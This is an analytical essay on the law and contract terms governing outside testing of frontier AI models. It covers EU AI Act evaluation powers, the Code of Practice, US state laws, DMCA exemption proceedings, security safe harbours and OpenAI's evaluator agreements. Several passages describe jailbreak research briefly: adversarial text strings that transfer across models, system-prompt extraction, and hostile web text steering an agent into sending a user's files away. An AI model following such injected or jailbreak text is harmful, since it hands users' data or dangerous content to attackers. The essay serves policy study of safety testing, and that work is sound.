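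Suppose a supplier builds a diagnostic tool for hospitals on one of OpenAI's models. The notified body's rights apply to the supplier, which has never had the model's weights. Under the amended Act, the supplier and OpenAI must specify in a written agreement what information and technical access OpenAI will provide so that the supplier can meet its obligations. Failing to do so can lead to a fine. The law therefore requires the two companies to agree on terms for access to the underlying model, but leaves them to negotiate what those terms are.

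The maker normally chooses and pays its notified body, an arrangement that worries Brundage and colleagues in AI auditing. A body that refuses many certificates may lose customers to one that refuses few. The Act limits this risk by barring makers from lodging the same application with two bodies, letting national authorities withdraw a body's designation, and having a public authority assess biometric systems that the police or immigration authorities will use.

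The July 2026 amendment goes further for one group of high-risk systems. Where a company builds such a system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment the Act requires. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the job at once if it performs badly. The maker still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it, which is close to what Brundage has suggested for AI audits. Few systems will be affected, because self-assessment remains the rule for most listed uses, and regulated products and police systems have separate exceptions. But the amendment shows that legislators can stop companies from choosing their own auditors without using public money to pay for the audits.

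### Who may see the results

Everyone who applies the Act, including the Commission, national authorities and notified bodies, must keep what they learn confidential. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* describes this duty, which covers trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must protect it against intruders and delete it when they have finished. The duty does not apply where trade-secret law itself allows disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities and notified bodies can still issue warnings.

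This is a firmer safeguard than an NDA because it binds every assessor from the start, without negotiation. But a notified body sends its conclusions and reasons to the maker, while the public may see only that a certificate exists and what it covers. A researcher who wanted to know how the assessor had tested a face-recognition system on darker skin, for example, would have no right to the report under this procedure.

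### What applies now

The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. One reason it gives is that standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Designation of notified bodies; confidentiality | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers | 2 August 2026 |
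| High-risk systems for listed purposes | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is generally exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (European Commission, 2025), but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

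The delay is a fair argument against relying on legislation. The Act became law in 2024, and its main form of outside assessment will start more than three years later. OpenAI and Anthropic took only a few months to test each other's models.

### The Commission's power to test general-purpose models

The leading proprietary models are general-purpose models. The Act doesn't require a notified body to approve these before release, but the Commission can test them itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, when the information the developer has supplied isn't enough. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of representatives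 from the member states. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lists what the European Commission may demand, including the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. Access may extend to every level that the developer's own employees have. This goes beyond even Charnock and colleagues' AL3 and is roughly what evaluators asked for in their letter of September 2026. The developer may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

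The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access. This is simpler than using an enclave to keep test questions from the developer, and it works with models of any size. But the Commission would have to trust the developer to obey, or find a way to check.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It finds them through an open call, a standing list, the scientific panel or ordinary public procurement. The developer has no vote but may send reasoned objections, for example about an expert's independence. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.

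That last test could be awkward to apply, because the outsiders with the most experience of frontier models, such as METR and Apollo, gained much of it by working with developers. The regulation requires the Commission to consider contracts with developers but doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have had them. This seems sensible, because a strict ban could leave the Commission with experts who had never had inside access to a frontier model.

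These powers are the strongest legal right of access described so far, but they belong to the Commission. An expert can't start an evaluation, and must keep business secrets confidential. Article 92 doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A developer might go for years without an evaluation, because the AI Office "may" conduct one but doesn't have to. Before asking for access, the office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue about the developer's own tests and safeguards, and a short-staffed regulator may well stop there. The July amendment entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but only within the limits of the normal EU budget.

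### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, but doesn't require them to bring in outsiders. The promise to bring in outsiders comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where "GPAI" means general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, and according to the Commission's page about the Code, the safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

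Before releasing a model, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test it for systemic risks, alongside its own staff. These evaluators must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for their management, and the signatory must not control their conclusions. They should get adequate access, including activations and a version with few safeguards where appropriate, as well as time, computing power and engineering help. They must have suitable security and agree to protect commercial secrets. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without their express permission.

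The Code lets a signatory skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, a comparison the signatory makes itself, using light benchmarks and what it knows of the two models' design. The second is when it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this second exception as covering developers that can't secure evaluators "after reasonable efforts". The exception is reasonable in a field with so few specialists, but a developer that offered unattractive terms would also struggle to find evaluators. The Code does require the signatory to treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

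After release, signatories promise more. They must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought, if it has one
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, with its chain of thought where available

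At this stage the signatory may look at the evaluators' results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk. It may not train its models on the test prompts or answers without the evaluators' express permission.

The signatory also promises no "legal or technical retaliation" over the testing or over the publication of findings. Evaluators have this protection as long as they:

- don't intentionally disrupt the service, unless the signatory has expressly allowed it
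- don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and keep any exposure to a minimum if it happens
- don't intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing flaws

These terms are better than those in HackerOne's safe harbour. "Technical" retaliation should cover closing an account, which HackerOne's wording leaves out. Several of the conditions apply only to intentional acts, so an evaluator who accidentally crashes a server keeps the protection. The disclosure procedure must say that the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, compared with 90 days in OpenAI's bounty policy. A longer delay is allowed only if exceptionally necessary,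 such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk.

Under these terms, an evaluator could send the 5,000 harmful prompts to the released model without paying, repeat the test on a version with few safeguards, and normally publish within six weeks. But the prompts would have to concern a systemic risk. Requests for help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack clearly qualify, while requests for insults or other people's copyrighted text probably don't, so the Code would not have helped Southen's work on Midjourney.

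The signatory also chooses the evaluators. It must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, but the Code doesn't define an adequate number of evaluators or give rejected applicants an appeal. An individual can in principle be an evaluator, since the definition covers natural persons as well as organisations. But because the promise not to retaliate appears alongside the promise of access, it most naturally protects the people the signatory has let in. A doctoral student who runs the same test from an ordinary account, without applying, still depends on the public terms for protection.

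The Code is also weak on enforcement. An evaluator who loses access after publishing a critical paper can tell the AI Office, but probably can't sue under the Code, because it sets out how companies will show a regulator that they comply. For general-purpose models, the Act gives a formal right of complaint to businesses that build on the model and doesn't mention researchers.

The Code's rules on reports also favour the regulator over the public. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, unredacted except where national security laws require redaction. This report includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. The signatory publishes a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial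 information from it. The Code leaves existing NDAs in place, so an evaluator who has signed away the right to publish a pre-release test does not regain it.

EU law gives researchers more access to online platforms than to AI models. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers who study the systemic risks of very large online platforms can apply to a national regulator for access to the platforms' internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. If the regulator approves them, the platform must comply or ask for changes on limited grounds, such as protecting trade secrets. A similar rule for AI models would take the choice of testers away from developers, which neither the AI Act nor the Code does for ordinary research.

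### American state laws and federal bills

American state laws have so far relied mainly on requiring developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. In the report, the developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe and justify the removals as far as they can without revealing those secrets, and keep the full text for five years.

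SB 53 doesn't give testers any access, but it may make their findings matter more. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an independent test that contradicted a published claim could interest the state's attorney general. The law also protects certain employees who act as whistleblowers, but an outside evaluator bound by an NDA probably can't rely on that protection.

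New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Like California's law, it lets developers decide whether to involve outside testers.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual duty is an improvement on the Commission's power under the AI Act, which the Commission may never use on a given developer. But "audit" is a broad term, and an auditor could read the developer's safety framework and confirm that staff had followed it without ever prompting the model. That would catch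 a company that ignored its own rules, but not one whose rules were too weak. If developers hire and pay the auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, the auditors will also face the same commercial pressure as notified bodies.

A bill in Congress would create a much stronger right of access. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a system without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The right would belong to the government, as with Article 92 of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do more for some testers. It would protect contractors as well as employees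 who report AI dangers to the authorities, and a contract couldn't waive that protection. Both bills will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by the start of January 2027.

### Agreements with government institutes

The American and British governments already test frontier models without such powers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. UK AISI also relies on companies' cooperation. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that autumn and published a report on the results.

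Unlike private evaluators, government testers don't need the developer's fees and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is good evidence that they can also do difficult technical work. The voluntary agreements have produced more such work than the high-risk part of the AI Act, which hasn't yet required any assessments.

A developer can still decline to hand over its next model, or hand it over only days before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI had no statutory power to insist on more time. Like METR, the institutes also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. A law that gave them a right to the model and a minimum period for testing would remove much of that pressure, and would not require them to publish anything dangerous. As under the EU's rules, independent researchers would still see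 only what the government and the developer chose to release.

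## Whether terms for software vulnerability research fit AI models

The terms for finding flaws in ordinary software are more settled than those for testing AI models, because software companies and the people who attack their products have had decades to work them out. Longpre and colleagues and HackerOne both borrowed from these terms for AI. But the terms suit programs that people install on their own computers, with flaws that an engineer can repair. A proprietary AI model runs on the developer's machines, and people often disagree about what counts as a flaw in it.

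### Copies and source code

A researcher who buys a word processor gets a copy of it, and can install it on a spare computer and feed it damaged files until it crashes. Downloaded weights give someone testing an AI model the same freedom. The word processor usually comes only as machine code, so the researcher may have to reverse engineer it to learn how it works.

Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and the licence lets them change and share it. Nobody needs permission to publish a flaw they find in the code.

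Some companies show their proprietary source code to selected outsiders under a review agreement. Microsoft, for example, has run its Government Security Program since 2003. Governments that sign up can read the source code of Windows and other products through a secure connection or at a "transparency centre", where they can inspect the code but not take it away. The programme lets a government look for back doors without exposing the code to Microsoft's rivals. It is not open to independent researchers.

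This is a useful precedent for supervised access to AI models, but a reading room wouldn't be enough. A programmer can find a mistake in source code by reading it, but nobody can tell how a model will answer a question about explosives by reading its billions of weights. An evaluator has to run the model and experiment on it, which takes computing power and much broader permission.

### The European right to test a program

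EU law stops sellers from banning some software testing by contract. Article 5(3) of the Software Directive (Directive 2009/24/EC) lets anyone with a right to use a copy of a program "observe, study or test" how it functions, to work out the ideas behind it, without the copyright owner's permission. They must do this while loading, running or otherwise using the program in ways they are entitled to. Article 8 voids contract terms that contradict this right.

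The EU's Court of Justice applied the right in *SAS Institute v World Programming* in 2012. SAS sells statistical software. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of SAS's learning edition, studied how the software behaved, and wrote a rival program that could run the same scripts. The learning edition's licence did not allow production use. The Court held that SAS could not rely on the licence to stop a lawful user from studying the program, even for a purpose outside the licence, as long as the user did not infringe SAS's copyright.

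SAS also sued in the United States, where the licence had much more legal effect. A jury found that World Programming had breached the licence and obtained it by fraud, and in 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $79 million.

Even in Europe, a seller could argue that a ban on publishing benchmark results is enforceable, because Article 5(3) covers testing but doesn't mention publication.

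### American protection for security research

American law has no equivalent general right, but it removes some of the penalties. The DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks has temporary exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress grants for three years at a time on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended more than two dozen.

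One of these, from 2015, covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device the program runs on, or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer system. People can therefore break the encryption on a smart doorbell they bought, but they need the company's permission to do the same on its server.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). CyberScoop calls this a hard-fought victory after years of advocacy by the security community. The policy doesn't cover people who look for flaws to extort money from a system's owner. It binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still prosecute under their own laws. A later administration could also withdraw it.

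Another part of the policy may be more useful to people who test hosted services. Prosecutors are not to treat a breach of a public website's terms alone as unauthorised access. They can treat access as unauthorised once the owner has expressly told someone to stay out, for example in a cease-and-desist letter. A tester who breaks a usage policy is therefore safer from prosecution than one who opens a new account after receiving such a letter.

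### From a private report to publication

Researchers and software companies usually handle security flaws by coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the company gets time to repair it, and the details are published afterwards. Publishing sooner could let attackers exploit the flaw before a repair is ready. Many researchers also set a deadline, so that a company cannot keep a flaw secret by never repairing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally gives 90 days and then publishes even if the company has not fixed the flaw.

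HackerOne's 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor, written for ordinary software, protects researchers from legal action by the adopting company during vulnerability research. HackerOne applies it to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the 2026 text for AI. HackerOne compares such standard wording to Creative Commons licences, which save people from interpreting a different document each time.

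Authorising tests can also benefit companies. Under some privacy laws, an authorised test that exposes personal data may not count as a data breach that the company must report. This is a weaker incentive for AI developers, since testing a model's answers often exposes no personal data.

IBM (2025) uses almost the same definition of good-faith research as HackerOne. A researcher who wants IBM's protection has to follow these steps:

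1. Look for a security flaw without flooding the network, tricking staff or taking data.
2. Use an attack only as far as necessary to confirm the flaw, then stop.
3. Tell IBM as soon as possible.
4. Give IBM a reasonable time to repair the flaw. IBM decides what is reasonable.
5. Publish, preferably no sooner than 30 days after the repair is available to the public.

In return, IBM treats the research as authorised, waives any of its terms that conflict with the policy, and promises not to take legal action. If somebody else sues, IBM will make the authorisation known.

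GitHub makes similar promises for research under its bug bounty and expressly authorises the work under the CFAA and the DMCA. It also keeps the sole right to decide whether a researcher who broke the rules acted in good faith, which HackerOne advises against. But unlike IBM's policy, GitHub's protects researchers whose reports affect another company's service. GitHub shares the details only after that company has promised in writing not to sue, and it names the researcher only with the researcher's written permission.

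### Testing a model without a copy

The European right to test software may not cover customers of a hosted model, because they don't receive a copy of it. Article 5(3) protects people who have a right to use a copy of a program, and the *SAS* judgment concerned software supplied to the customer. A ChatGPT user could argue that sending a prompt amounts to running the program, but would still have to identify the copy they had a right to use. It is also unclear whether a model's weights are a computer program. If they aren't, Article 8 doesn't override the developer's contract. OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering applies except where the law overrides it, so a tester would have to identify such a law.

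The American exemption has the same problem, because a tester needs the operator's permission to bypass access controls on its server. The U.S. Copyright Office would have "significant reservations" about exempting research on servers that researchers have no right to access. One of its concerns is cost. Every prompt to a hosted model uses the developer's computing power, whereas a researcher who crashes a word processor at home costs the seller nothing. Cost is a fair objection to someone who evades usage limits or uses a string of free accounts, but a weak one to a researcher who pays for each prompt through the API.

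Security researchers have long had this problem with websites, which also run on other people's servers. Companies solved it by giving researchers permission in advance. IBM's and GitHub's policies cover online services as well as installed programs. Such a safe harbour therefore suits hosted models better than a copyright exemption does, if the developer offers one.

Permission to test a model doesn't by itself stop the developer from changing it. Academic researchers complained to the Copyright Office that developers made undocumented changes to models during tests and blocked access to word probabilities that had previously been available. Neither IBM nor GitHub promises to keep an old version running for researchers. Researchers testing ordinary software don't need that promise because they can keep the installer.

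### Bias and bad advice

Software safe harbours generally cover a "security flaw or vulnerability". Some AI flaws fit this description well. If hostile text on a web page makes an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger, there is an attacker, a victim and a breach of security. The description fits much less well when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in reply to a polite question, or a hiring tool marks down applicants with foreign names, because nobody has attacked the system. A researcher who relied on IBM's policy to test a hiring tool for bias would have to persuade IBM that bias is a security flaw.

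In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, suggested that biased or discriminatory output might qualify as a security flaw under the existing copyright exemption, because correcting it would make the system safer. The U.S. Copyright Office declined to adopt this reading. Nobody had asked it to expand the security exemption, and it thought research into bias was distinct from security research.

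HackerOne's 2026 text for AI deals with the definition by covering unintended outcomes as well as vulnerabilities, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are unintended. Everyone would agree that a program that reveals its users' passwords is faulty, but developers disagree about what a model should refuse. The Copyright Office cites a study that tested jailbreaks in 13 forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, which included malware and hate speech but also political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice. One company may forbid its model to give financial advice while another sells a model for that purpose, so the same answer could be a flaw in only the first model.

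The most useful findings in safety research may concern behaviour that the developer intended. A developer might decide that its model should answer detailed questions about drug doses, and a doctor might show that the answers endanger patients. A safe harbour that covers only departures from the developer's own rules would not protect the doctor.

### Failures that come and go

A good report of a software flaw lists the steps that trigger it, and an engineer who follows them normally sees the same failure. An AI model, however, can answer the same prompt differently each time. At an October 2024 workshop described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Rumman Chowdhury, who headed the non-profit Humane Intelligence, gave this as one reason AI evaluation is more complex than software testing. The cause of a harmful answer is also hard to identify, which makes the problem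 harder to fix.

Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in 20. A developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and could in good faith close the report as impossible to reproduce. To be 95% confident that a repair had brought the failure rate below 1%, the developer would need about 300 runs without a failure. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty avoids much of this trouble by accepting only attacks that work at least half the time, but a failure that happens once in 20 tries can still hurt many people if millions use the model.

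The rule that a researcher must stop after confirming a flaw causes a bigger problem. In the test of a 98% refusal rate, the first harmful answer would come after about 50 prompts on average. A researcher who followed IBM's rule would then have to stop, having shown that the model can fail but not how often. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy similarly limits researchers to what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. The rule makes sense for a database flaw, where one stolen record proves the flaw and taking more would only harm people, but in tests of a model the failure rate is often the whole finding.

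Two results cited by the U.S. Copyright Office show why. In one study, OpenAI's filters failed to block phishing-related content 60% of the time, even though the testers made no attempt to defeat them. In another, safeguards built with a toolkit from the chip maker Nvidia blocked 97–99% of harmful requests but also 2–5% of helpful ones. A single example from either study would have been nearly useless, and even the 200 requests behind the Nvidia figures were a rather small sample. A safe harbour for AI should let testers continue until they have a large enough sample, perhaps with a limit on volume to protect the service.

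### Flaws without a patch

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the company can repair the flaw. An engineer can often correct a software mistake by changing a few lines of code, but a filter that blocks one jailbreak of an AI model may miss a slightly reworded version, and further training reduces harmful answers without eliminating them. Customers can also undo the repair by training the model further. The U.S. Copyright Office cites research in which further training on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

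IBM recommends publication 30 days after a repair, so researchers might never be able to publish a flaw that nobody can repair. A fixed deadline, like the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues proposed, suits AI better because researchers can publish even if the developer has only reduced the failure rate.

Software companies want time between releasing a repair and publication of the flaw because millions of customers still have to install the repair. Users of a hosted model get a repair at once, so when the developer can fix the model, this delay can be much shorter. A long delay makes sense only if the same attack works elsewhere.

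An attack that works on one AI model often works on others. In a 2023 study that the Copyright Office cites, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of seemingly random text that made models answer forbidden requests. They developed the strings on models with public weights, then tested them on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Someone who found such a string today would have to decide which developers to tell, and one developer's fix wouldn't protect the others' users. People who had downloaded a vulnerable model might never get a fix.

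Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to test software security, raised a related problem at the 2024 workshop. A flaw in a model behind an API also affects every company that has built a product on that API, and he didn't know whom to tell. In software testing, he had standard rules on whom to notify and when. For AI flaws, he would write a paper and post it online, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

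Software has also had some flaws of this kind. In 2017 researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, design weaknesses in processors from several competing companies. Chip makers, cloud services and operating system makers worked on them in secret for about half a year before the flaws became public in January 2018. There was no clean patch, and some fixes slowed computers down. The industry still managed a joint response, but the group that knew in advance was necessarily small, and many affected companies learned of the flaws when the public did.

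Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a version for AI, called coordinated flaw disclosure, at the same workshop. It would include fuller model documentation, automatic checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes. Its scope would change as people found new uses for AI. The dispute process is probably the most valuable addition, since a developer and a researcher may disagree about whether there is a flaw. GitHub's rule on third parties would also be worth copying. A researcher who tells OpenAI about an attack that also works on Claude could then be sure that OpenAI wouldn't pass on the report until Anthropic had promised not to sue.

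### Harmful answers as evidence

A software researcher can usually prove a flaw harmlessly. Someone who finds a way to run any program on a victim's computer customarily demonstrates it by opening the calculator. But to show that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher has to obtain at least part of the explanation, which may be more dangerous than the jailbreak that produced it.

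IBM tells researchers who come across sensitive data to stop testing, notify the company and not share the data. This works for a customer's bank details, but not for a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the tester has to count the harmful answers. Terms for AI could instead limit which topics testers may use and how much of each answer they keep, and specify how securely they must store it.

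Researchers already take some precautions when they publish. Among the studies cited by the U.S. Copyright Office, one printed seven examples. Another put a few shortened answers in the main text and four complete ones in an appendix, after a warning. Others withheld the answers. A tester can also replace dangerous questions with harmless ones, such as requests for a made-up secret, that the model has equally strict instructions to refuse. However, the model may refuse requests for weapons recipes more reliably than requests for the secret.

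### The request for an AI exemption

The Copyright Office had to consider many of these differences in 2023 and 2024, when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new DMCA exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a firm called OpenPolicy supported him but asked for a much broader exemption, covering any AI system and any undesirable output, including sexual imagery and copyright infringement. Klyman, Longpre and other academics also gave their support. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of AI safety research.

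The opponents were ACT, an association of app makers; Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners; and the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. No AI developer is named among them. The two licensing bodies feared that the exemption would cover disc players and televisions with AI features. Joint Creators II argued that contracts were stopping the research, and that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

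In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last argument. She first narrowed the request to generative AI on hosted services, because supporters had given no examples of research on other systems that the law had hindered. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. But the supporters had to show that the ban on breaking digital locks was what stood in its way, and the U.S. Copyright Office found that none of the three barriers they described was likely to involve breaking a lock:

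- *Accounts.* A login does control access, and hacking through one could break the law. But the researchers described using valid passwords in ways the terms forbade, or opening new accounts after a ban. Most federal trial courts that have considered the point hold that using a valid password is not circumvention, even without permission.
- *Rate limits.* These tell users to slow down. A researcher who spaces out the requests is obeying the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
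- *Safeguards.* An almost endless variety of prompts get through a model's filters and training. A jailbreak is another prompt, which the system processes like the rest. It may defeat the purpose of the safeguard without disabling it.

The Register also found little evidence that fear of the DMCA had stopped anyone. Researchers testing jailbreaks had cut back their work on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Southen had opened two more Midjourney accounts after his bans and finished his project. In both cases the obstacle was the company's power to block accounts. Other researchers had attacked ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard without reporting any trouble.

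In a letter that August, the Hacking Policy Council (HPC) and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) had cited the many signatories of an open letter as a sign that unclear legal protection was discouraging research. The Register wanted concrete examples of work abandoned because of the DMCA. This is a demanding test because people rarely publish anything about studies they decided not to do. But the supporters included many of the researchers most likely to know of such cases, and they didn't supply one.

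The Register of Copyrights also recommended against the exemption because exempting conduct that was probably already legal might imply that similar conduct without an exemption was illegal. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but supported an exemption. It thought jailbreaking could be illegal if it extracted a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model is trained not to reveal. OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical of seeking this kind of information, so the disagreement matters in practice. NTIA also argued that the DMCA could discourage researchers who had already accepted the risk of breaking a contract, because the penalties for circumvention may be higher.

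The refusal harms most independent researchers less than it seems to, because the official who advises on these exemptions thinks that ordinary jailbreak tests probably don't violate the DMCA. Her view is consistent with the New York ruling on robots.txt files, but it doesn't bind a court, and she based it on what she called a thin record. Still, it suggests that a developer gives up little by promising not to bring DMCA claims over such tests. Waiving its terms of service and keeping the researcher's account open would be a bigger concession and would help the researcher more.

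An exemption could make a difference for models that run on a customer's own device. A phone may contain an encrypted AI model, and a researcher who decrypted it to look for bias would be circumventing an access control. The phone's owner would meet the existing exemption's requirement that the device be lawfully acquired, but that exemption covers only security research. The supporters mentioned devices in their proposed wording but gave no examples, so the Register didn't have to decide the question.

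### The next rulemaking

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) describes the current round. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026. The Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing all except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and must go through the full procedure again. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030.

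Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the Office also received 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions and sorted the contested requests into ten classes. Gayed doesn't list all ten, but names classes for captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, none of which would cover tests of AI models. The Office confirmed that one existing exemption lets researchers at non-profit universities break digital locks to compile training data for AI.

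Supporters of the ten classes must file their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, and final replies are due on 22 March 2027. Anyone seeking an exemption for AI research outside those classes has missed the deadline and would normally have to wait for the next round, whose exemptions would start in October 2030.

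## Who approves publication after pre-release testing

Copyright exemptions and safe harbours can help people who test a released product, but what an evaluator may publish after pre-release testing depends on its contract with the developer. In November 2025 OpenAI published passages from its contracts in an appendix to its post on external testing, so outsiders can work out which findings OpenAI could block.

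### The wording OpenAI published

OpenAI calls the passages "illustrative excerpts from our agreements" and doesn't say who signed which agreement. The passages seem to come from at least two contracts. In two of them, the evaluator is the "Supplier", which performs "Services" and produces "Supplier Work Product". The remaining passage has a "Researcher", a "Disclosing Party" and a "Receiving Party".

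Under the supplier wording, the evaluator either "retains" the right to use its work for research, academic publication and education, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. A company can license back only what it owns, so under some of these agreements the evaluator's findings apparently belong to OpenAI. The right has three conditions:

- The use must not be commercial.
- It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has expressly permitted this in writing.
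- The evaluator must submit the work to OpenAI and get its written approval before publishing or disclosing it.

The last condition gives OpenAI a full approval right, because it covers everything the evaluator wants to publish from this work, including text that contains no secrets. The passages set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing. The EU's Code of Practice normally lets a company delay findings about a released model for no more than 30 business days. Under the ban on commercial use, a firm that sells its testing could put its findings in a journal, but probably not in a paid report for another client.

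"Confidential Information" includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work the evaluator produced by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. A result can therefore stop being confidential on the day of the launch, but an evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to warn the public of a danger before then. The definition also covers "versions and snapshots", so results from an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during development) can stay confidential after OpenAI launches a later one.

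The other supplier passage defines confidential information more broadly, to include all of the evaluator's work product, whichever model it came from, and whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology. The definition also covers the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator might need permission to tell readers that OpenAI had the right to approve the report.

The researcher wording is less restrictive. Its duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. It also exempts information in a non-commercial publication if OpenAI has approved it in writing, or if it results from a version that the public can use. A researcher may disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the passages mentions voluntary reports to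 a regulator.

### Applying the wording to three findings

Suppose an evaluator investigating the 98% refusal rate wants to publish three findings. The first is that the released model refuses only 95% of the prompts. The second is that a helpful-only version, which OpenAI never releases, gives usable advice on a dangerous laboratory procedure. The third, based on a confidential OpenAI file, is that the company left out the hardest prompts when it calculated the 98%.

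| Finding | Supplier wording | Researcher wording |
|---|---|---|
| The released model refuses 95% | OpenAI can block it | The evaluator can publish without approval |
| The helpful-only version gives dangerous advice | OpenAI can block it, with no time limit in the passages | OpenAI can block it for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret |
| The 98% leaves out the hardest prompts | OpenAI can block it, with no time limit in the passages | OpenAI can block disclosure of the file for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret; its power over the bare conclusion is less clear |

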